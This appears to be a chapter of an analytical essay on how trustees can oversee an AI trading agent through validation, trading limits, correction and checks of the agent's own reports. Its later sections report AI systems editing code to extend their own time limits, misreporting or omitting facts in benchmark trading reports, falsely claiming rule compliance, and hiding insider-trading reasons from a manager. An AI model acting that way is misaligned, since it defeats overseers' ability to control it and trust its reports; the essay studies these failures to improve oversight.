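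The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components, nearly all of which are things a bank "may" do. Some principles of model risk management may be instructive for validation. A bank may adapt how often it validates, and how independent the validators are, to the potential consequences, the system's rate of change, its randomness and its reliance on vendors or on continuously updated models. These are the right complications, but the list includes no method for dealing with them. The rigour of testing also depends on how much is at stake. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is useful if a bank's agent sells insurance against crashes.

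The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before the system takes it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The choice may depend partly on the number of actions. If the endowment's agent places 300 orders a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes ten hours a day. Reviewing orders one at a time can also miss a long series of purchases that each look reasonable but together tie up the scholarship money.

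Internal reports may cover important uses of AI, the people accountable for them, significant changes, incidents, exceptions to controls, compensation to customers, concentrations of risk and the results of checks. All of these describe the present or the past, except the results of checks, which might include tests of new situations. A board could receive all of this information every quarter and still be unable to predict what its agent would do if a large bank failed.

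### Validating the endowment's agent

Suppose a bank runs the agent for the trustees and its validators apply the three parts of validation anyway. Outcomes analysis fails because the agent has no single output to compare with an outcome. If a loan model estimates a 2 per cent risk of default, the validators can check that estimate against how many borrowers default. The agent sends an order to sell 400 shares, which can't turn out to be true or false. The validators could judge the agent by its returns, but they would need decades of data to separate skill from luck.

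Validators can still carry out part of the test by making forecasts from the agent's holdings. Banks already do this with value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small fraction of days, such as one in a hundred. SR 11-7 uses value-at-risk as an example of back-testing. For a $200 million fund with 12 per cent annual volatility and normally distributed returns, the one-in-a-hundred daily loss is about $3.5 million. Validators can calculate this from the current portfolio without knowing why the agent chose those holdings.

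In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed that figure two or three times. Even if the forecast is right, five or more such losses would occur in about one year in nine, assuming bad days are independent. A one-year test isn't very sensitive, because if large losses were twice as common as forecast, the fund would still have four or fewer in about 44 per cent of years. SR 11-7 also recommends checking whether the bad days cluster, since five in one fortnight suggest a problem that five spread over the year might not.

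Value-at-risk assumes that the portfolio doesn't change, which is nearly true over one day for a fund that trades slowly. But by next September the agent could have replaced everything in it. To judge whether the college will have enough cash for scholarships, the trustees therefore need a forecast of what the agent will choose to hold, not just a one-day forecast from today's holdings.

Ongoing monitoring works poorly when a strategy changes between reviews. If the vendor replaces the underlying model every four months and validation takes six weeks, the bank must either keep running the old model during validation or use an unvalidated model about a third of the time. If an agent revises its own strategy every night, the strategy will change many times before a six-week validation is finished.

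Both versions of the guidance tie validation to changes, but someone must decide which changes need it. SR 11-7 requires validation of "material" changes, and staff can usually judge whether a change to a loan model is material from what they altered. A language model's behaviour can depend heavily on a single sentence, such as Wang's instruction to hold cash in uncertain or falling markets. A new version of the underlying model could have no visible effect or as large an effect as that instruction, and staff won't be able to tell which from the release notes.

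The best remedy in SR 11-7 is to run the old and new models in parallel and compare both with what happens. The bank could do this with the two versions of the agent, letting only the old one place orders. Within weeks, it would learn whether the new version kept much less of the fund in assets that can be sold quickly. It would learn very little about which version earns more, and nothing about how they behave during a bank failure unless one happened in those weeks. To test their behavior in a bank failure without waiting for one, the validators would have to run both versions on invented prices.

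Conceptual soundness is hardest for a bank to assess when a vendor withholds the model. Under SR 11-7, the bank should require the vendor to explain the product's design, disclose its limitations and supply test results. If the vendor won't show its code, the bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and its own record of outcomes. SR 26-2 keeps roughly this approach and lets either the bank or an outside party do the validation.

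With an AI agent, the vendor may not have the missing information either. The vendor might be a small trading company that writes the instructions and the links to the broker but rents the language model from a large AI company. It could give the bank everything it wrote and still be unable to explain how the model weighs a high return against assets that are hard to sell. It also can't promise that the model will remain available, so the contingency plans SR 11-7 recommends for when a vendor stops supporting a product matter more for AI agents than they did for loan models.

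Validators can still do sensitivity analysis from outside the agent. They can give it the same portfolio and news, lower the price of bank shares by 10 per cent, and see what it sells. They have to repeat each test because an agent's choices can vary even when its input stays the same, as they did between Wang's runs. A small difference after changing an input might therefore be due to that variation.

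The validators also need to say beforehand what would count as a bad result. This was easy with the loan model, since lenders expect more debt to mean more risk. It's much less clear how many bank shares a good investor should sell after a 10 per cent fall. Without an expected range, they can describe what the agent did but can't say whether it passed.

Benchmarking takes the range from a source other than the agent. The bank could compare the agent with a simple mix of shares and bonds, or with a second agent built on a different model. SR 11-7 warns that a difference doesn't prove the model wrong, and that a close match can give the bank false comfort. For example, two agents might both neglect the scholarships because their instructions don't mention them.

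The rules for vendors may change again. In November 2026 the agencies extended the public comment period on separate vendor proposals (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### Foresight or an expected range

This guidance could support either side of the dispute about direction. On one reading, a bank must foresee what its models will do. Validators compare a model's performance with prior expectations, predict how its outputs will respond to inputs, look for the conditions in which it fails, and test scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations". Under SR 11-7, the documentation should be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates. A bank that could do all this for an agent would have most of the foresight the trustees lack.

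The other reading is that a bank only has to know a model's limits and the range in which its results should fall. SR 11-7 describes models as imperfect simplifications and treats some inaccuracy as normal. It permits banks to use vendor models whose code they have never seen. It also allows for a model that a bank can't properly validate before use, for example because there is too little data. The bank must then document the problem, inform senior management and others who rely on the model, and reduce the uncertainty with other controls. SR 26-2 goes further by accepting substitutes for a review of the theory.

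The second reading fits the text better, especially since 2026. But an expected range is a forecast, because somebody has to state it before the results are in and can be wrong. A bank that expects between 11 and 29 defaults has foresight in the rough, statistical sense that the trustees need, although it can't say which borrowers will default. So the guidance gives quite a lot of support to the idea that a principal needs only modest foresight, but little support for doing without foresight altogether.

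How modest this is depends on how wide the range is, and neither version sets a maximum width. A range is useful when it's narrow enough to change the decision. Suppose the college needs to be able to sell 20 per cent of the fund within a month. If the validators can only say that the agent will keep between 5 and 60 per cent in assets that can be sold that quickly, they will almost certainly be right, but they won't have helped the trustees. If they expect 25 to 40 per cent under one draft mandate and 5 to 15 under the other, the trustees know to sign the first, even if no one can predict the individual trades.

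The range also has to be for something the principal cares about. Validators work from the model's design objectives and business uses, so they can miss a need that was left out of the mandate if nobody tells them about it. The college may still notice the need through effective challenge if the reviewers include someone from the office that pays the scholarships. That person will probably ask how much cash there will be in September, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

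The guidance allows people in different roles to have different degrees of foresight. Developers document the model, validators test it, managers hear about its limitations, and the board makes sure the overall risk is within its tolerance. This resembles the tracing condition, which a system can meet if one person involved understands its possible effects and accepts responsibility for them. The board can rely on the validators' forecasts without being able to reproduce them. But it has no forecast to rely on if no one at the bank, the trading vendor or the AI company knows how the agent would respond to a falling market.

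When validation isn't feasible, SR 11-7 requires other controls, such as limits on how a bank uses the model. The agencies warn that the effect of conservative adjustments to a complex model may not be obvious, and they want banks to justify any claim that a model's outputs are conservative. The same caution applies to an agent's mandate. If the trustees lowered their volatility ceiling from 12 to 8 per cent, an agent might respond by holding more government bonds. It might also sell more insurance against market crashes, if its mandate allows that.

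## Steering by limits and correction instead of forecasts

A lower volatility ceiling could lead the agent to sell more crash insurance because the ceiling's effect depends on the agent's strategy. Other limits work whatever the strategy is. For example, if the trustees' broker rejects every order to sell crash insurance, nobody has to predict whether the agent would try to sell it. People who think a principal can direct an agent without foresight rely on limits like this one. They would have the trustees restrict what the agent can do, watch the results, and correct whatever goes wrong.

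Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which finds and remedies them. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. A car's fuel injector works too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers rely on strict limits, which they can set because they know the injector and the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood don't think anyone can design such controls for a system whose context keeps changing or whose range of action is open-ended.

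### Acting on a forecast or on an error

Feedforward control acts on a cause before it has an effect, while feedback control acts on an error that has already appeared. Suppose a house should stay at 20 degrees. On a cold night it loses a degree an hour, and the radiators take an hour to warm up. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 19 degrees will let the house cool to 18. A controller with only an outdoor sensor can turn on the heating as soon as the weather changes, so the house may never cool. But this controller depends on a prediction of how much the cold will affect the house. If someone has left the oven on, it will overheat the kitchen and be unable to detect the error.

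In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered feedback inferior to responding before an error occurs, because feedback can never remove the error completely. They use a cow's temperature as an example. With feedback, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat only after its blood has cooled. But in an icy wind, nerves in the skin sense the cold, and the cow starts warming itself before its temperature drops.

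The trustees would be using feedback if they told the agent to raise cash after a report showed too little, and feedforward if they told it in spring to raise cash because they knew the scholarships were due in September.

The trustees need to know whether a correction will reduce a problem or worsen it, even if feedback spares them from having to predict the problem itself. Suppose they respond to a shortage of cash by lowering the volatility ceiling, and the agent responds by buying property, which appears stable because the agent values it only once a year. The correction makes the shortage worse, because property is slow to sell. The trustees could find this out by trying it, provided they can recover from the mistake.

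### Whether a good regulator needs a model

If the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is right, trustees who steer an agent well must have a model of it, and correction would be a kind of foresight after all. The theorem itself is more modest. It concerns a regulator whose action R, together with the state S of the system it regulates, determines an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcomes,

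H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread. The theorem is that the *simplest* regulator with the lowest possible entropy chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

The proof is short. Suppose a regulator heats the house on 75 per cent of cold days, so the house is comfortable on those days and chilly on the other cold days. The entropy of the outcome on cold days is then 0.81 bits. It falls to 0.47 bits if the regulator heats on 90 per cent of cold days, and to zero if it always heats. Whenever a regulator mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by shifting towards one of them, so an optimal regulator never does this. It might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but then it can drop all but one of them without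 changing the entropy, which leaves one action for each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions mirror the system's states, so "heat when it is cold" is a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that only copied the system's state would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, which the trustees don't, and it doesn't cover every good regulator, despite their paper's title. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but consider these unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

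Low entropy also doesn't mean a good result, because an agent that lost the whole endowment every time would have zero entropy.

Later versions repair some of this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to be partly random. Wentworth considers a regulator that gets its information in two stages and must store as little as possible in between. For instance, the trustees might read a report in June, keep only their notes on it, and learn in September whether they are facing a bank failure, a large bill or a complaint from a donor. Suppose any difference in what the June report implies about the portfolio would change the best decision in at least one of those situations. Then the shortest notes that still let them decide optimally must preserve the probability of every possible state of the portfolio, given the report, which most people would call a model.

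*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers all good regulators but reaches a weaker conclusion. Virgo and colleagues call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it keeps things within an acceptable range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. This includes a doorstop, because an observer can credit it with one belief that never changes. They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in.

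Much like the doorstop, the broker's ban on selling insurance works without responding to anything the agent does, so the trustees can impose it without a real model of the agent.

Pursuing a variety of distant goals is different. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can achieve goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that someone who sees only which action the agent picks for each goal can work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is at most

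√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 for an agent that can handle 21 steps and 0.05 for one that can handle 201. There is also a proof that no such estimate is possible for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

Their theorem assumes a fully visible environment whose rules never change. A market doesn't meet those assumptions, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem is about what an agent knows about its world, not what a principal knows about the agent, but the same reasoning applies to a principal if the agent is treated as part of the principal's environment. If the trustees could reliably steer their agent to many different results several steps away, their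 own choices would contain a good model of how it responds, but they don't need such a model to keep it from investing in tobacco.

### Limits and the time they take to work

Trading firms use several kinds of limit. A position limit caps how much of something the firm may hold, and a loss limit is meant to stop trading once losses reach a set amount. Pre-trade checks reject bad orders before they reach the market. A kill switch cancels outstanding orders all at once.

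Since 2011, the US market access rule, 15c3-5, has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The European Union's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm, a technical standard called RTS 6, requires maximum order sizes and price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price. It also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem and a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

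None of these controls involves predicting what a strategy will do. A collar of 5 per cent blocks an order to buy a $50 share at $53, whether the order comes from a neural network or a typing error. (RTS 6 also makes firms test their algorithms before using them, so its drafters evidently didn't think limits were enough.)

Pre-trade checks are weakest against many small orders. A maximum order size of $1 million would block a single order for the $4.1 billion of futures sold in the 2010 flash crash, but not 4,100 orders of $1 million each. To catch those, the firm has to add them up, and somebody or something has to act on the total. That takes time, and meanwhile the losses grow:

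final loss = limit + loss rate × delay before trading stops.

Suppose a firm has a loss limit of $50 million and an algorithm is losing $10 million a minute. If the firm takes 20 minutes to stop trading after the loss reaches the limit, it loses $50 million + $10 million × 20 = $250 million. With a limit of zero, it would still lose $200 million. Keeping the $50 million limit but cutting the delay to one minute would reduce the loss to $60 million, so in this case stopping quickly matters much more than lowering the limit.

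The formula still requires a forecast. The firm can choose its limit and measure its delay in a drill, but it has to estimate the loss rate, which depends on what the strategy does at its worst. If the trustees' agent sells crash insurance, for example, it could lose a third of the fund between Friday's close and Monday's opening. A loss limit of 10 per cent would not prevent this, because the loss would jump past 10 per cent when the market opened.

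Stopping the trading may not stop the losses. A kill switch that cancels unexecuted orders leaves the firm with everything it has already bought, and selling those holdings can be expensive.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test by the company Sakana AI of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, in which the testers set time limits for experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A limit in the agent's instructions, or in a file it can edit, is therefore less secure than one at the broker.

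### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, had a position limit, a monitoring system and staff watching it, but still lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the order was complete. The program still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the program's eight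 servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly and the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but it kept buying. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

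The unwanted trades went into an account with a position limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly, Knight was adding about $2.5 million every second and would have passed the limit almost at once. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring system showed positions without showing the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell which source was causing the growth. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

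Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they already know enough about a system, can observe what it is doing, and have some control over it. A pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but they took most of an hour to do anything effective about it, while the faulty trading cost roughly $10 million a minute.

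Knight's case is nonetheless good evidence for limits. The firm could have stopped the disaster by comparing the orders leaving the program with those going in, a control that the SEC found missing. This check would not have required anyone to understand Power Peg or predict the market. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the market access rule.

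### When many funds cut risk at once

A limit that stops trading instantly can still cause harm if it works by selling. In the second week of August 2007, several quantitative share funds suffered very large losses while the market as a whole barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated these losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type that each day bought shares that had just done badly and bet against shares that had just done well.

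The simulated strategy lost 1.2 per cent on Tuesday, 2.8 per cent on Wednesday and 2.9 per cent on Thursday, then gained 5.9 per cent on Friday. Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded money or to reduce risk elsewhere. Its trades pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. These funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too, which caused further losses on Thursday. Friday's rebound fits this account, since prices should recover once forced selling ends.

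Funds of this type borrow heavily. One that borrowed enough to multiply those returns by four would have been down about 25 per cent by Thursday evening, but only about 7 per cent by the end of Friday if it kept its positions. If its loss limit forced it to sell everything on Thursday, it would have kept the whole loss, and its selling would have added to other funds' losses.

(This is an inference from simulated returns, and Khandani and Lo presented it as a hypothesis. But it explains both the losses and the quick recovery, which bad luck spread across many separate strategies would not.)

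A fund manager could have known exactly what the fund's own loss limit would do and still have had no idea what would happen that week, because the outcome depended on what other funds held and where their limits were. A ban on certain trades doesn't have this problem, but a rule that forces the agent to sell is itself a small strategy, so the trustees need some idea of what it will do in a falling market.

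### Rules in advance, inspection afterwards

Limits like these protect against disasters, but the trustees also care about things that are hard to express as a number. Baum and colleagues would cover these in the document of rules and values that a principal writes before the agent starts. The document's conditions for handing a decision back to the principal could depend on how uncertain the agent is, how unfamiliar the situation is, how much is at stake, or whether the agent's behaviour is drifting. The trustees might write that the agent must stop and ask before doing anything that would leave less than a quarter of the fund in assets it can sell within a month.

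The principal later reviews the agent's actions together, looking for patterns, rather than one at a time. The head of the research group might find that the AI secretary has forwarded unpublished manuscripts half a dozen times. Each recipient had a good reason to ask, but together these emails have spread confidential work much further than the head wants. The head may not have known how much they cared about confidentiality until they saw this. The head then revises the document, and the cycle starts again.

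This has an advantage over forecasting, because recognising a harm is easier than anticipating it. The trustees may never have imagined that an agent could tie up the scholarship money, but they might notice this in a list of holdings. The disadvantage is that a harm may have to happen before anyone learns from it. The head of the group can apologise to a neglected student and see them next week, but the college can't replace a third of its endowment. Baum and colleagues suggest that principals could first try a draft on a simulated agent, which would catch some of these harms but again relies on forecasting.

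The cycle can break down if the principal leaves out something important or never properly reads the records, if the system fails to turn the document into a form the agent can use, or if the agent doesn't follow it. Revisions also have to reach the agent before the next inspection. If current technology can't meet their requirements for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues want the principal to delay using the agent rather than settle for less.

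Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that their proposal would create an illusion of control. A principal with a detailed document, regular inspections and a history of revisions will look in control whether or not any of it affects the agent. They accept that the proposal could become what they call "oversight theatre". They claim only that it makes the illusion easier to detect, because the document must give reasons others can examine, inspections must look at patterns of behaviour, and the principal has to answer for harms even if all the paperwork is in order.

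A more direct test is to change the document and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as it did when Wang told a trading model to hold cash. If the trustees alter a rule that should matter and the behaviour stays the same, even well-documented inspections give only the appearance of oversight.

### An operator who could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who worked in much this way for at least six months. She had no formal training in software engineering, but used AI coding agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. She could not have written the code herself, so she couldn't realistically review it line by line.

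Instead, she kept control of the changes that mattered. An agent proposed an approach, which she approved or sent back. The agent then wrote the code, automated tests ran, and a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's work reviewed the result. She then tried the new feature on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live version without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to the live data. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions.

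The arrangement worked well for things she could try out herself, but much less well for things she could learn about only from other software, such as whether a backup was usable. Several monitors checked that backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if ten checks out of 100 never ran and the other 90 passed, the pass rate would be 100 per cent.

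In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it automatically, which disrupted the practice's operations. Correcting a suspected fault without understanding it can do more damage than the fault itself.

She responded by having the agents recreate a known fault and confirming that the relevant check caught it. The trustees could test a loss limit the same way, by feeding invented losses to a copy of the agent's system and timing how long it takes to stop.

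The study covers one person and one platform, and the operator helped create both the system and the process for governing it, which may have made the account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla checked the interviews against project records where they could, but they don't claim that the platform was secure or that the method would work elsewhere. The case shows that a principal can keep authority over consequential changes without following each decision behind them. She still relied on some foresight, however, because trying a feature on a private copy is a way of predicting what it will do on the live one, and she had this evidence before she approved anything.

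### When correction can replace foresight

Correction would help the trustees a lot if it came in time. Choosing blindly between their two draft mandates was worth 6 on average. Suppose they can spot the harm to the scholarships before September and reverse it with a loss of 3. The bad draft is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 2, and choosing blindly is worth 8.5 on average. To do as well without correction, they would need a forecast that is right about 81 per cent of the time.

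If the trustees notice the harm only with probability d, the average is 6 + 2.5d. A strategy they fully understand is worth 7, so the opaque one is better as long as they notice the harm more than 40 per cent of the time. If the harm is 30 instead of 8, the average is −5 + 13.5d, and they have to notice it more than about 89 per cent of the time for the opaque strategy to be better. The trustees can also combine forecasts with correction. With a forecast that is right three times in four and a reliable way to reverse the harm, they would average 9.25.

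Correction can replace foresight only if the harm is visible, slow, reversible, and measured by someone other than the agent. The harm must take longer to do its damage than the trustees take to notice it, decide what to do and undo it. If they meet monthly and need two months to sell an asset at a fair price, they can correct a problem that builds up over a year, but not one that arrives in six weeks.

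The measurement has to come from a source other than the agent, because whatever makes the agent misjudge the fund could also make it misreport the fund. The bank that holds the endowment's shares can supply an independent list of them, but this only helps if someone reads it.

Tobacco shares easily meet all these conditions. If the agent buys some, they appear on the bank's list the next day, and the trustees can sell them for about what they cost. The trustees don't need to predict whether the agent will buy them.

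The scholarship case is less clear. The shortage builds up over months, and anyone who thinks to check can calculate it from the holdings. But if the assets take a year to sell and the trustees discover the problem in March, they are too late to get a fair price by September. They might still find a buyer at a discount, and the size of that discount would determine whether correction is good enough.

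A runaway program like Knight's is visible, but it acts too fast for people to correct, so only an automatic limit will help. The trustees can also see an agent selling crash insurance, but the trades look like steady profits until the crash, and by then it is too late to reverse them. The trustees can forbid such trades without forecasting the agent's strategy, but they first have to know that the trades are dangerous.

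## How accurate an agent's own reports are

Trustees can correct an agent only if they know what it has done, and they learn most of this from the monthly report. If the agent writes that report, the trustees rely on the agent's own account of what it bought, why, and whether it kept to the mandate.

An agent's report on its own actions can contain false statements. It might say that 25 per cent of the fund can be sold within a month when the true figure is 15 per cent. It can also list only real purchases but omit the crash insurance the agent sold. Or it can give a reason the agent invented afterwards, such as explaining a sale of bank shares by a profit warning that the agent found only after selling them. An agent can do any of these things without intending to deceive.

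Trustees who can see the broker's records can catch false statements by checking a random sample of the agent's statements against them. If one statement in ten is false and they check 20, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. But they could check every statement and still not find the crash insurance, because the agent never mentioned it. Omissions are the hardest fault to catch because the agent chooses what to report. To notice one, the trustees have to start from a complete record of trades or already suspect what is missing. An invented reason is easier to catch because it appears in the report, and someone might notice that the profit warning given as the reason for a sale came out after the sale.

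### Copying figures from a receipt

Tian and colleagues tested about the easiest report an agent could be asked to write. In *FIDES-Live*, ten language models each traded six cryptocurrencies at live prices, starting with $10,000 in pretend money. About every 15 minutes, each model decided whether to trade. The software filled or rejected its orders and gave it a receipt. The model then had to report its cash, total account value, holdings and the number of orders filled in that round, and add a short prose summary. A report passed if it had exactly the requested fields and all the figures matched the receipt.

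The study covered 7,299 cryptocurrency account-rounds, each one model's turn. Of the reports that could be scored, 90.81 per cent passed, which is rather low for copying, but the rate varied widely between models. Eight models passed at least 99.7 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 83 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 only 14.33 per cent. Yet 98.73 per cent of DeepSeek's trading decisions were valid, meaning that the software could read them and they contained only permitted kinds of order. Someone who checked only whether DeepSeek's decisions were valid would have had no reason to doubt its reports.

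Much of this was a formatting problem. Of the 668 failed reports, 397 were unreadable, nearly all because of malformed JSON, a standard data format. The other 271 were readable but had wrong figures or fields. DeepSeek's readable reports were unreliable too. It wrote 538 of the failed reports, and 90 of its reports passed. If all 397 unreadable reports were DeepSeek's, 141 of its readable reports failed, and its pass rate among readable reports was 90 out of 231, or 39 per cent. That is the highest the rate could be. If all 271 readable failures were DeepSeek's, the rate was 25 per cent.

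One report had the correct cash, account value and holdings, and its summary correctly stated that there had been no orders, but it listed two filled orders. Another report listed 1,584,655,368 filled orders for a round that had none. A person would ignore that figure, but a program that adds up a month's orders might include it.

Tian and colleagues did not score the prose, so the trustees can't learn from their results how often a summary was wrong while the figures were right, or whether the models' stated reasons matched their orders. The models placed orders in only 3 per cent of their valid decisions, so most reports described rounds in which nothing had happened. This doesn't seem to have inflated the measured accuracy, since reports were about as accurate in rounds where a model tried to trade.

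### Facts that a report leaves out

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons as well as the figures. It gave 13 models simulated accounts and had them trade Chinese shares in ten companies three times a day from March to June 2026. The models traded on 1,070 of the occasions that the researchers audited in full, and 781 of these (73 per cent) had at least one gap.

A gap meant failing any of eight checks. The four execution checks tested whether the model filed a valid report, and whether the number of shares in its report, in its order and in the system's reply matched the change in its account. Two evidence checks tested whether the report represented its sources correctly and whether it dealt with the most important facts. The last two tested whether the model was right about its own holdings, costs and cash, and whether the trade made sense given its previous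 trade in the same share. Cases with records too sparse to judge also counted as gaps, although only 30 of the 781 occasions were included for that reason alone. Because a single failure counted as a gap, the 73 per cent figure does not measure how often the model lied.

The most common problems involved evidence. To detect omissions, annotators first listed the important facts in the news and company announcements available at the time, without seeing the model's report, which way it had traded or how the share price moved afterwards. Once the list was final, they checked the report against it. A report could disagree with the annotators about a fact as long as it addressed it. If it cited a company's rising revenue as a reason to buy but ignored large losses described in the same document, that counted as an omission.

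The annotators flagged omissions in the reports on 613 of 1,384 trades, or 44 per cent, and problems with citations or facts in the reports on 399. Only 163 trades had reports with both. Someone who checked every cited fact against its source would therefore have found nothing wrong in the reports on 450 of the 613 trades where annotators flagged omissions.

If the endowment's agent left out the shortage of scholarship money as often as these reports left out a key fact, and the trustees had no other source, they would notice the shortage 56 per cent of the time. If they could then reverse it in time, that would be enough to make the opaque strategy worth choosing when the harm is 8, but not when it is 30.

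Newer models make far fewer false statements about their own accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported its account on 49 per cent of the occasions when it traded. Liu and colleagues later ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol through the same months and found no gaps in execution or in its account reports, but 41 of its 96 trades had evidence gaps. They also gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ten past situations each, and found gaps in two of Astra's and five of GPT-5.6 Sol's, all of them omissions. These samples are small, but they suggest that omissions will persist longer than false statements as models improve.

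It's less clear how much the omissions affect performance. A model may have considered a fact without mentioning it. When Liu and colleagues replayed the trading accounts without the trades that had evidence gaps, the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. But deleting the same number of trades at random raised it by 5.3 points on average, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return of the original 13 models, 10.8 per cent, with evidence gaps 68 per cent of the times it traded.

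The trustees can copy the annotators' method with little effort. Before opening the report, they could list what it ought to cover, such as how much cash the college will have in September and whether the agent has sold any insurance. The list would include only what they think of, but they would no longer depend on the agent to raise those topics.

### Claims that the agent kept the rules

An agent can also follow a rule but explain poorly how it did so. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in live markets for about 30 days with pretend money. In one version of the test, each model had trading rules and had to explain which ones it had checked. A program scored whether its trades followed the rules, and a language model scored its explanations. On scales from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847 for following the rules and 0.623 for its explanations, while Gemini 3.1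 Pro scored 0.872 and 0.882.

Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek based some of its compliant decisions on a mistaken view of its own portfolio. Suppose the trustees allow no more than 10 per cent of the fund in any one company. The agent believes it holds 2 per cent in an airline, actually holds 5, and buys another 4. It now holds 9 per cent, so its statement that it kept to the limit is true. If it had bought 7 per cent instead, it would hold 12 and report 9. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke such a limit because they added up existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly.

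An agent's explanation sometimes contains the evidence against its own claim. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a share's price may not move more than 10 per cent in a day. An older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, far beyond the limit. It still ordered a sale of 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules, but the market software rejected it.

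### Reasons invented after the event

The best-known example of an agent inventing a reason is in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). GPT-4 played a trading agent at a fictional firm that was doing badly. A colleague sent it a tip about an unannounced merger, but its manager had made clear that the firm did not approve of insider trading. GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway. When it reported to the manager, it consistently hid the real reason and gave an ordinary one, such as market trends.

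The researchers knew the reason was invented because they could read the private reasoning in which GPT-4 decided to conceal the tip. The manager in the story saw only the report. Its claims about market trends might all have been accurate, so checking them would not have exposed the deception.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes much the same behaviour by Llama-3.1-8B in a similar insider-trading scenario. The model decided to present its purchase as the result of additional analysis, and when the manager asked, it attributed the profit to luck. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what the strongest current models would do with an insider tip.

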